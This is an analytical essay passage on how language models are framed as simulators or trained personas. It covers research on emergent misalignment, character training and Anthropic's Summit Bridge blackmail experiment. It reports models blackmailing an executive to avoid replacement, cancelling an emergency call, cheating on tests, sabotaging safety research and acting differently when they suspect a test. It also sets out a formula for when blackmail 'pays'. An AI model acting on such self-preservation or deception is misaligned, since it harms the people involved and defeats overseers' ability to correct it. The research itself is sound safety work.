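Critics replied that it would be clearer to say that a model predicts the next token. A model predicts what would follow if the text had somehow been in its training data. Beth Barnes, in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, describes people who imagined that an ideal model could simulate a particular computer and reveal its passwords, though the model might instead predict a password somebody made up.

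Barnes also gave a model the title of a blog post, without the post, and asked for the post's account of the history of the field. The model summarised the missing post anyway, probably because documents on the internet often have parts missing. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* gives a similar case, in which a model writing as famously truthful characters reviews films that don't exist. In a faithful simulation, such a character would admit to never having heard of the film. Next-token prediction explains the result better than simulation does, since a reviewer's name and a film title usually come before a review.

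Ryan Greenblatt (2023), in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, objects that "simulation" suggests a single author when a prediction covers many possible ones. Given an opening line about the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub, one model put the probability that it came from the satirical newspaper The Onion at about 90 per cent, but could not identify which of the paper's writers was responsible. The mixture formula already includes many possible authors, so the objection is mainly to the word "simulation".

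Greenblatt's second point, which matters more for safety, is that a model can predict human text very well and still write text that no human would. If a model always gives a 1 per cent probability to a word that never occurs in its training data, its perplexity rises by only about 1 per cent. But when the model writes 1,000 words, the chance that this word appears at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. Training has not constrained what the model does after that word.

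One reply to Barnes defends the simulator frame as a correction to two worse ideas, that GPT-3 was a rational agent and that it was a parrot without understanding. That seems right, though correcting old mistakes doesn't provide a theory of what models will do. Some readers took the frame too far and concluded that a simulator of human writers could never do better than humans, but the mathematical results of 2026 contradict this.

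### From choosing prompts to training a character

Training after pretraining is a more serious problem for the simulator view. Reinforcement learning rewards whole replies, and now often rewards an agent for finishing a long task. The consequences of a model's output therefore affect its training, so janus's argument that a pure predictor would not seek power no longer applies to the model. Barnes also suspected that a model could absorb an agent it was simulating, perhaps by accident.

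Hubinger and colleagues ask whether a model remains a predictor after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind that uses people's ratings. Under what they call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, the training acts like a very informative prompt, giving more weight to characters whose replies score well. They cite a result by Korbak and colleagues that supports this when developers penalise the model for moving away from its pretrained probabilities P₀. If r(y) is the reward for a reply y and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

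P(y) ∝ P₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

This has the form of Bayes' theorem, with the reward in place of evidence. If the pretrained model is helpful 10 per cent of the time, and helpful replies earn a reward of 1 while others earn 0, then a β of 0.5 raises the share of helpful replies to 45 per cent. A β of 0.1 raises it to more than 99.9 per cent.

But the formula describes only the model's replies, not the process that produces them. A predictor of a helpful character and an agent that pursues high scores could give identical replies in training and behave differently elsewhere. Training might turn the first into the second by keeping the parts that predict a helpful agent's choices and discarding the rest. Hubinger and colleagues found their hypothesis plausible but uncertain. Even if it is true, the reward doesn't determine which character the model plays, since a helpful AI and an AI pretending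 to be helpful would both score well.

Prompts were also a weak form of control once companies were selling chatbots to the public. The company writes the opening instructions, but the user writes much of what follows and can steer the model towards another character. Further training can supply far more evidence about the intended character than fits in a prompt, and it affects every conversation. For companies, the practical problem had become how to make one character reliable. The simulator frame remained in use, however, and *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning* (Petillo, Herrington and colleagues, 2025) concluded a series on what it means for alignment to think of language models as tools, agents or simulators.

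Their solution went against part of Hubinger and colleagues' advice, which was to have models predict humans rather than AIs. Commercial assistants are AI characters, and a model playing one can draw on everything people have written about AIs, including dangerous ones. Developers therefore have to influence what kind of AI the model plays, which is how Marks and colleagues describe post-training in their persona selection model.

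## The AI assistant as a character and the training of its persona

How developers should correct an AI assistant's misbehaviour depends on what kind of thing the assistant is. If it is an inflexible computer program, each fault is a separate bug, and training on more cases like the one that failed may be enough. If it is an alien with inscrutable goals, human psychology is no guide, and good behaviour in one situation is little evidence of good behaviour in others. If it is something like a digital human, a fault may be a sign of bad character, and developers can reason about it roughly as teachers reason about children. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think the human comparison sounds the least likely of the three, given how little a neural network resembles a brain, but they have found it the most useful.

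Their persona selection model, published in February 2026, applies the comparison to the character, not the network. They gave a base model the start of a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. The model continued with David writing a lukewarm reference. To write that, it needed some account of what David wanted and how he would act on it. Readers can discuss David's ambition without supposing that the software is ambitious. Marks and colleagues treat the Assistant in a chat as another character of this kind. In their view, post-training makes the Assistant more knowledgeable and helpful but doesn't change what kind of thing it is.

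### Training as evidence about a character

The model comes with a rule for predicting what training will do. Take a training example with a prompt x and a reply y, and ask what sort of character would say y in response to x. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. If c stands for a possible character, Bayes' theorem gives

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c),

which is the formula for a text's hidden author applied to the Assistant.

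Suppose a user asks for a simple program, and the reply contains a security hole that the user didn't ask for and the Assistant doesn't mention. Suppose also that three characters might have written the reply.

| Character | Weight at first | Chance of leaving such a hole | Weight after one example | Weight after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 94% | 2% | 51% | 0.1% |
| Careless | 5% | 20% | 27% | 7% |
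| Malicious | 1% | 80% | 22% | 93% |

A malicious programmer is more likely than an honest one to want to hurt people in other ways, so a model that has learned only to write bad code may start to give sinister answers about politics or medicine.

Now suppose the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to show a class what to avoid. All three characters would probably supply it, so the code, though as insecure as before, is no longer evidence of bad character. If each supplies it 90 per cent of the time, that figure cancels out of the formula and the weights stay at 94, 5 and 1 per cent, however many examples the model sees.

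The rule also covers some cases unrelated to harm. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was the number in the 1880s. This fits the rule, since someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although the training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Developers can therefore change a character by training the model on descriptions of it, as well as on examples of its behaviour.

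### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for the rule comes from Betley and colleagues (2025). They trained GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. When they then asked the models about unrelated subjects, some answers expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. On a selected set of open-ended questions, the retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

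*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model. The effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues used secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational. The educational version matters most because the code was still insecure and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed.

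Anthropic found something similar when it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks. The model also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the training prompts asked for the cheating, the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to act the part of a bully in a school play.

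The formula predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. In the table, three bad examples make malice 93 per cent likely, so 6,000 should make it practically certain. Yet GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to about four questions in five. A malicious character might behave well most of the time, but it is more likely that the examples don't act as independent evidence in training. If they did, inoculation would be very fragile. A hundred examples would multiply the odds of malice by more than 200 even if the malicious character agreed to write insecure code only slightly more often than the honest one, 95 per cent of the time rather than 90.

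A rival explanation, given in the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that narrow training "erodes safety alignment", so the model may be losing a good character rather than acquiring a bad one. Someone who accepted this would protect the earlier safety training, for instance by mixing some of it into the new examples, instead of changing what the new examples imply. Simple forgetting can't fully explain the effect, since the educational examples should have caused about as much forgetting. But a model could both lose some of its safety training and move towards a worse character.

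### Looking for the character inside the network

If training selects a character the model had already learned, some trace of that character should exist before the training starts. Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a trace in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits GPT-4o's internal activity into many features, each active on certain kinds of text. Several features became more active in versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment. They called the most influential one the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening this feature made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better.

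The feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in text of the kind used in pretraining, so the bad training had apparently strengthened something the model had learned from such characters. This is better evidence than the behaviour alone, because Wang and colleagues could change the behaviour by changing the feature.

Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Both training data and instructions in a prompt could move a model along these directions. This fits the claim that training and prompting both work by changing which character the model plays.

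Lu and colleagues mapped the characters a model can play and found what they call the Assistant Axis, with the Assistant at one extreme, near helpful human professionals. When researchers push a model's activity towards the other end, it seems to stop identifying itself as an AI assistant. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, move it in that direction without any intervention, and it then behaves less like the Assistant. The axis is already present in base models, where it seems to represent people who resemble the Assistant. Post-training therefore appears to position the model among characters it learned in pretraining.

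Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be biased. Features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that appear later, which could explain why researchers find characters. Post-trained models do have some features that pretrained models lack. In one study these made up less than 1 per cent of the total, but such features often concern refusals or questions about the model's emotions. Teaching models to refuse harmful requests is a large part of safety training, so a small number of new features could still matter a good deal.

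Chatbots' behaviour provides more colourful evidence. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", it continued with "making paperclips". Anthropic seems unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but making them is the standard goal in stories about AI takeover.

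Language models also make mistakes that no person would, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 while solving much harder problems. Marks and colleagues reply that a novelist who doesn't know when water boils can't write a chemist who does. That is reasonable, but a theory is difficult to refute if it can attribute any inhuman behaviour to the limits of the underlying model. The experiments with requested and unrequested bad code are more convincing, because the same result from both would have counted against the theory.

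### Role models, a constitution and honest refusals

One of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI. If it infers the rest of the Assistant's character from the AIs in its training data, it may draw on HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Marks and colleagues therefore want developers to add stories about admirable AIs to that data. This seems most useful for traits that few fictional heroes have, such as being comfortable with being switched off, having no lasting memory and working alongside thousands of copies of themselves.

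Tice and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by adding descriptions of either good or bad AI behaviour to models' early training. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions about what an AI should do in various situations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports that models trained on descriptions of bad AIs chose the aligned answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for those trained on descriptions of good ones.

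Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes a particular character in detail. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read, whereas an engineer's specification doesn't need to be read by the machine it describes. It uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default. Marks and colleagues see the document as an attempt to create a new archetype of an AI assistant, which post-training then brings out. Anthropic's *Alignment* page now lists developing the "ideal persona" for Claude among the alignment team's tasks. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that Claude may not live up to the description, and applies the document only to its general-access models because some specialised models don't fully fit it.

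Thinking about character also changes which replies developers should reward. Suppose a company gives its chatbot confidential instructions, and a user asks what they are. "I don't know" and "I can't say" both keep the secret, so a tester who checked only for leaks would score them equally. But the first reply is a lie, and a dishonest character is much more likely to give it than an honest one, so rewarding it should make the Assistant more likely to lie about other things.

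Marks and colleagues have the same concern about training an assistant to deny that it has emotions. The model might learn that the Assistant has none, or that the Assistant has them and hides them. One alternative is to train the assistant to reply that nobody knows whether AIs have emotions, and that its developer trained it to give this stock reply.

Marks and colleagues recommend that developers generally treat the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does. Most people in the training data think they deserve moral consideration, and many resent being forced to do dull work without pay. If the model gives the Assistant similar beliefs, the Assistant may also resent its developer and might sabotage it. Training the Assistant to disclaim moral status could make this worse by producing a character who hides its resentment. Marks and colleagues would rather make the Assistant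 genuinely comfortable with its work, and they suggest that developers might have to give up uses that no plausible character would accept.

This argument is prudential and doesn't require anyone to settle whether AIs are conscious. Acting on it could backfire, because companies' statements about their duties to AI end up on the internet and then in the next model's training data, where the model may learn from them that assistants have grievances. The same theory implies that developers should carefully consider how they explain such a policy, as well as whether to adopt it.

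### Teaching Claude reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of character training at Anthropic and measured how often a model misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The averages for Claude Sonnet 4 were roughly as follows.

| Further training | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
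| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI does nothing wrong | 15% |
| About as many tokens, but the AI also discusses the ethics of its choice | 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same | 1% |
| 3 million tokens in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour in near-copies of the test had surprisingly little effect. One explanation, based on the persona selection model, is that good behaviour alone is ambiguous. An AI that has a chance to blackmail someone and doesn't may be good, or it may not have thought of blackmail. If it explains why blackmail would be wrong, it is much less likely that it simply didn't think of it.

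The advice dialogues used about a twenty-eighth as much data as the largest set of dilemmas and did as well, even though the AI in the dialogues never had to act. Their quality depended on Claude rewriting its own draft replies to match the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned actions was 19 per cent.

A low rate of misbehaviour on a test can mislead if the training resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on the dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in them but not in separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, hardly ever chose blackmail, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

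Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, which reduced its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and showed characters setting boundaries or coping with self-criticism. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different specifications, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values, which shows how much such documents can matter. In the formula, the documents changed the initial weights, so the same examples led to different characters.

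Other results are less encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This supports the theory because it suggests that safety training improved one character and left others largely unchanged. But it is also a weakness that anyone can exploit by choosing another name. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself.

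One of the findings has little to do with the idea of a character. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools to training conversations where the tools were of no use, and varied the background instructions, the model improved faster on the dilemmas. More varied training helps most machine-learning systems, so some of the benefit of stories and advice may also come from variety.

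OpenAI had already obtained a mostly negative result with the documents from Tice and colleagues. Its researchers took a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about good AIs, another on the same number about bad AIs, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training that could have hidden a difference between them.

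On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies scored in the expected order, though with smaller gaps between them. In realistic conversations, the copy trained on text about good AIs and the copy trained on text about bad AIs mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the copy trained on text about bad AIs did better. When the copies worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

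Stories about bad AIs helped, which would be surprising if models simply copied the AIs they read about. The researchers suggest that any discussion of misalignment may make the issue more noticeable to the model, so it learns good habits faster later. Anthropic used different stories, models and later training, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that role models alone are not enough, and that their effect depends on what else the model learns.

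In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs to study models' internal workings to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect alignment. Lindsey, who helped write the persona selection model, mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems aimed cyber attacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The results on older models still show that some kinds of training carry over better than others, but even the best available method can leave large gaps.

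Claude Mythos 5.2 can also solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so people who read only what it writes may miss more of its reasoning. Lindsey therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. If training has given the model a reliable character, these monitors will rarely detect problems.

### Whether anyone is behind the character

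Persona training can make an AI safe only to the extent that the character controls the AI's behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities but leave open whether a network might have agency outside any character. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, preferring some future outcomes, working out how to bring them about, and acting accordingly.

The view at one extreme compares the network to a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that people in AI often draw wearing a smiling mask. On this view, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant because doing so serves them. It could change what the Assistant says to suit those goals, much as an actor playing Hamlet could slip in a speech about actors' pay. In an unfamiliar situation, it might stop playing the Assistant altogether.

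At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program. Every goal belongs to a character, as in janus's account of simulators. Post-training might still add something simple, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, without creating a new agent.

The router view lies between them. On this view, the network has learned a fairly simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. Suppose a company rewards its chatbot for keeping users talking. The network could learn to detect when a user is getting bored and switch to another character. It would then pursue longer conversations even though none of its characters cared about them.

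A router could also deceive people without any character telling a lie. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions the 2024 Olympics. Since Bob doesn't know what happened there, a researcher who searched the network for signs of lying could find none, but the user would still get a false impression of what the system knows.

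The evidence so far doesn't show which of these views is right. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. The user would ask for help with a dice problem if it came up heads and with poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many versions of the test, its base model gave both outcomes about equal chances.

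The text in that message went as the Assistant would have wanted, even though the Assistant wasn't speaking. Someone who holds the shoggoth view can say that the network itself has acquired preferences. A defender of the operating-system view can answer that the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters. The model may also have learned to predict stories that turn out well for the Assistant.

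Another observation counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it completed the text as if the request were part of a computer file. An agent with a settled purpose of its own would presumably show signs of it outside conversations too, though a cautious one might not.

There are general reasons to expect an AI assistant's behaviour to come mostly from characters learned in pretraining. Pretraining has already taught the network to simulate many agents with many goals, and adapting one of them is easier than building an agent from scratch. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. But neural networks have also learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, without data from human games, so enough training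 can produce skilled pursuit of a goal with no human character behind it.

### Shaping a persona as training grows

The amount of post-training matters because an agent without a character could develop during reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues saw no sign that their model of the assistant as a character had become less accurate during 2025, when companies substantially increased post-training. They think the model could become much less useful later, especially if AIs learn jobs that no person has ever done, such as directly controlling hundreds of factories at once.

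| View | What persona shaping can achieve | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | It could align the whole assistant | Keeping later training from changing the character |
| Router | It could make each character safe | Controlling how the network chooses between characters |
| Shoggoth | It improves the mask | Finding out what the network wants, or limiting what it can do |

Even on the most favourable view, the developer would have to check the rewards for every task as training grows, including tasks that seem to have nothing to do with ethics. If a coding task rewards cheating, each success is evidence that the Assistant is a cheat, and there may soon be far more coding tasks than stories about honest AIs. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where the rewards encourage it.

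A larger training run could make a router more sophisticated, and so more of a problem. A simple router probably has an aim that developers can predict from the rewards, such as keeping users talking, and they can test for it. On the shoggoth view, more training could make the hidden agent more capable while persona training taught it to appear more trustworthy. Developers who believed this would have to rely on containment and on examining the network's internals, much as they would with a rival species.

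The sceptical argument in *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is that training data contain no example of a kind artificial superintelligence (ASI) for post-training to select. Suppose a model on the way to ASI reasons about as well as the cleverest human writers, and reinforcement learning rewards its best attempts, which are better than anything a person has written. The parts of the network that imitate people would contribute less to those attempts, so training would strengthen other parts and weaken the link to a human character.

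One reply is that training which improves a model's mathematics needn't change its values. Developers can also repeat character training at intervals, and they can draw on fiction such as Iain Banks's Culture novels, which depict many benevolent superintelligences. The sceptic answers that a human wrote those novels, so they show how a person imagines a superintelligence rather than how one would actually think. This objection seems right about ability but weaker about values, because a writer doesn't have to be a genius to show what kindness is. Even so, using such stories in training doesn't establish that the model's values would continue to control its new abilities.

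Another participant worries about a character with rebellious impulses that it suppresses while people can still correct it. If it later came to believe that it no longer had to care what people thought, it could act on those impulses without any change in its personality. This brings back the difficulty that good behaviour from a weak AI is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave, even if there is nothing behind the character.

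Developers would benefit from being able to see how a model's character changes during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which had contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. If developers found with this method that ordinary coding rewards were making a model more deceptive, they could change those rewards instead of adding more stories about honest AIs to its training data.

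## One experiment explained in four ways

Developers can change the pressures that produced a trait only if they know what those pressures were, and people who describe AI differently tend to suspect different ones. The best-known test case is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues studied how 16 models from several developers behaved when an employer planned to replace them or changed direction in a way that conflicted with their goals. In one scenario, many of the models blackmailed the executive responsible.

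### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

The model played Alex, an AI that managed email for a fictional company called Summit Bridge. It could read the company's messages and send its own without approval. In the main version, its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. It learned from the inbox that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was going to wipe it at 5 p.m. and install a system with different goals. Other emails revealed that Johnson was having an affair. Salib (2025) adds in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* that in some versions colleagues had already tried and failed to change Johnson's mind, which made persuasion look hopeless. Fortune (2025) describes the remaining choice as accepting replacement or attempting blackmail.

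Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. With 100 runs per model, the gap between 96 and 80 per cent is too large to be chance, but the gap between 80 and 79 per cent could easily be. The researchers also ran comparison versions, which Salib and VentureBeat describe.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
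| No threat to the AI and no conflict over goals | No blackmail |
| Replacement by a better system with the same goals | Models still blackmailed |
| Conflict over goals, but no threat to the AI | All 16 models leaked confidential documents at least sometimes, from 4 per cent of runs to all of them |
| Instructions not to endanger people or use private affairs as leverage | Blackmail fell from 96 to 37 per cent |
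| Claude Opus 4 first considers whether the scenario is a test | Blackmail in 55.1 per cent of runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and 6.5 per cent where it concluded that it was a test |

In a more extreme scenario, a fault trapped Johnson in a server room with too little oxygen, and the AI could cancel the call to the emergency services. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* reproduces the rates for ten models. Seven cancelled the call more than half the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. Willison also quotes Anthropic's caveats that the researchers had deliberately closed off the ethical options, which models generally preferred when available, and that Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use.

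A member of Anthropic's alignment team later said the point was to have something "visceral" to describe to policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). The scenario suits that purpose because anyone can picture it. It is less suited to explaining the blackmail. The version without a threat or a conflict also has no plot, so its zero rate of blackmail fits several explanations equally well.

### An agent that wants to survive

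Someone who sees AI as a rival species would say Alex was protecting itself, because a deleted system can't pursue any goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains the blackmail this way, and so does Salib.

The argument makes a prediction. Suppose that Alex cares only about its goal, which is worth V if somebody keeps pursuing it. A successor would do so with probability s. Blackmail stops the replacement with probability b and has a cost c, such as any reluctance to do harm. Blackmail then pays if

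b × (1 − s) × V > c.

Let V be 100, b be 0.5 and c be 10. If the successor is certain to have different goals, blackmail gains 50, which outweighs the downside of 10. If Alex is 90 per cent sure that the successor shares its goals, blackmail gains only 5, so Alex should accept replacement.

The version in which the successor shares the model's goals is therefore hard to explain by goal preservation. Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, argues that goal preservation can't account for it. But Claude Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that it could not verify the new system's priorities, and an agent that doubts its successor shares its goals still has a reason to resist. It's also possible that the models valued survival for its own sake.

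Whichever it is, the natural remedy to infer from the species frame is to limit what such a system can reach, or to withhold it. Salib instead prefers legal incentives for the AI systems themselves, as in the earlier proposal with Goldstein.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) gives a reason for caution about explanations like this one. It compares research on AI scheming with 1960s and 1970s attempts to teach apes language, and criticises both fields for basing many claims on anecdotes. A few striking passages of a model's reasoning are anecdotes too. The comparison versions are better evidence, but they show that the threat mattered without showing why.

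### A badly instructed tool

An engineer would start with Alex's instructions and permissions. Alex had a broad goal with no stated limits and could send any message to anyone. Nobody in the coverage of the study gives this as a complete explanation, but the researchers' advice contains most of it. VentureBeat reports that they recommended limiting agents to the information they need, taking care when assigning specific goals, and requiring human oversight of irreversible actions. This advice is close to the security principle of least privilege, plus a better objective.

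The explicit prohibitions tested part of the explanation. They reduced blackmail by more than half, but the models still blackmailed people in 37 per cent of such cases, which is too often for a commercial product. Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers, called the models' disobedience a failure of training.

Later work shows that a model can blackmail without being given a bad instruction. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, ran the scenario on Qwen3.6-27B without giving it any goal, and it blackmailed in 121 of 240 runs. They then tried different goals on a copy that they had trained further. This copy blackmailed in 11 of 60 runs with no goal, and a goal of putting results before ethics raised that to 23 of 60. Under three other goals, including one about developing AI safely, it blackmailed in a total of 19 of 180 runs.

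The tool frame can also locate the fault in training. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) attributes misalignment in agents to goals that training specified wrongly. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, and concluded that the main problem was that nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. An engineer would recognise the mistake of preparing a product for only some of the conditions it will face.

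### An insider with a grievance

The study's subtitle describes language models as potential "insider threats", the security term for people who misuse access their employer gave them. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) develop the comparison for the US government. On their account, an insider risk requires only authorised access and actions that damage national security, not intent to harm. An agency could therefore treat a model as an insider risk without deciding whether it has goals.

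Most existing programmes define an insider as a person, so they don't cover AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing models in the settings where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and specifying in advance which behaviour would lead to a model losing its access.

Summit Bridge neglected precautions that many employers take with human employees. It let one system read the mail and send messages unsupervised, and it discussed Alex's replacement in the inbox that Alex managed. Employers often cut off employees' access as they tell them they are being dismissed. Dividing the duties would extend what Pistillo and colleagues propose: one system would read the mail, and a person or a second system would approve outgoing messages.

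Employees can also take a complaint to someone other than the manager who made the decision. Hryszko reports that when Gomez gave ten models a comparable channel, under outside control, in a 2025 experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 38.73 to 1.21 per cent.

But the prospect of dismissal or prison, which restrains a human insider, means little to an AI system that expects to be deleted at five o'clock. The *Systematic Survey* also uses "insider threat" more narrowly, for an agent that passes every test before release and misbehaves only afterwards. The Summit Bridge models don't fit that definition, because they misbehaved during a test.

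### A character in a thriller

Under the simulator frame, the scenario reads like a thriller and the model continues it. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and, because its safety training didn't cover the situation, fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave in such stories. Anthropic had raised a similar possibility in the original study. Willison quotes its warning of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's advice that a gun on the wall in the first act should go off later.

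The formula for a text's hidden author shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 99 per cent of texts about office email are ordinary records and 1 per cent are thrillers. An affair and an imminent AI shutdown appear together in 1 in 100,000 records and 1 in 100 thrillers. A text with both is then 91 per cent likely to be a thriller. If the AI turns to blackmail in 80 per cent of those thrillers and 1 per cent of those records, a good predictor will continue with blackmail about 73 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show that a model could blackmail often without any stable wish to survive.

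The remedy is to change the stories that the model learns from and the character it plays, as Anthropic's later training did.

| Frame | Why Alex blackmails Johnson | What should reduce it most | Where the explanation comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Survival serves its goal | Removing the threat to the goal | Salib and *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*; the step to containment is an inference |
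| Tool | It has a broad goal and wide permissions | Better instructions or training | Pieced together from the researchers' advice and the *Systematic Survey* |
| Institution | It has access, a grievance and no supervision | A channel for objections | Pistillo and colleagues on insider risk; dividing duties is an inference |
| Simulator | The story calls for it | A different character or less dramatic cues | Kutasov and colleagues, including the remedy |

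### Which change stopped the blackmail

The third column gives four different predictions. Of the changes to the scenario, Gomez's channel reduced blackmail the most, to about 3 per cent of its original level, while the explicit prohibitions reduced it to 39 per cent. The models still resorted to blackmail when their successor was like-minded. Of the changes to the model, Anthropic's newer training worked best, and Claude Opus 4.5 never blackmailed in the same tests.

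This seems to support the institution and simulator frames, but the experiments used different models and versions of the scenario, which can greatly affect the results. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96 per cent of runs in 2025, but in Hryszko's version, where it gave a single reply instead of acting over many turns, it blackmailed or otherwise coerced people in only 2 per cent. Hryszko suggests that added safeguards or the simpler set-up could explain the difference.

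Use of the channel is also ambiguous evidence. If an objection had any chance of delaying the wipe, an agent that wanted to survive would use the channel too, since it carries less risk than blackmail. To separate the two explanations, researchers could offer a channel that records objections but can't affect the decision. An agent with a grievance might still use it, whereas one concerned only with survival would gain nothing by doing so.

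The species and simulator explanations differ most clearly in what they predict when Alex thinks the wipe is real. Under the species explanation, Alex wants to survive and should blackmail more often, whereas under the simulator explanation it is following the conventions of a thriller and should blackmail less often, because real offices seldom work like thrillers. The tool frame predicts no difference as long as the instructions and permissions stay the same. The institution frame also predicts no difference, unless a real company would supervise Alex more closely.

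The rates of 55.1 and 6.5 per cent clearly favour the species explanation. But the researchers didn't assign the beliefs. Claude reached its own conclusion in each run, and whatever led it to call the scenario real may also have led it towards blackmail. A defender of the simulator frame could say that Claude was playing two characters, an AI in danger and an AI being tested, and that the second behaves well in most writing about AI tests.

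Sutradhar and Roger came closer to a proper experiment by telling their trained copy of Qwen that the mailbox was real. The copy blackmailed in 13 of 120 runs without this statement and in 8, 13 or 20 with it, depending on where in the prompt they put it. The lack of a clear change fits the tool frame best, though the copy rarely suspected a test in the first place, so there was little suspicion for the statement to correct.

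Another result counts against a simple version of the thriller explanation. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave Qwen2.5-32B choices between doing harm and losing a goal. They first stated each choice in a few lines, then set it in a fictional scenario. The model was less likely to choose harm in the fictional version. On their fitted line, a 99 per cent chance of harm in the short version corresponds to about 8 per cent in the fictional one.

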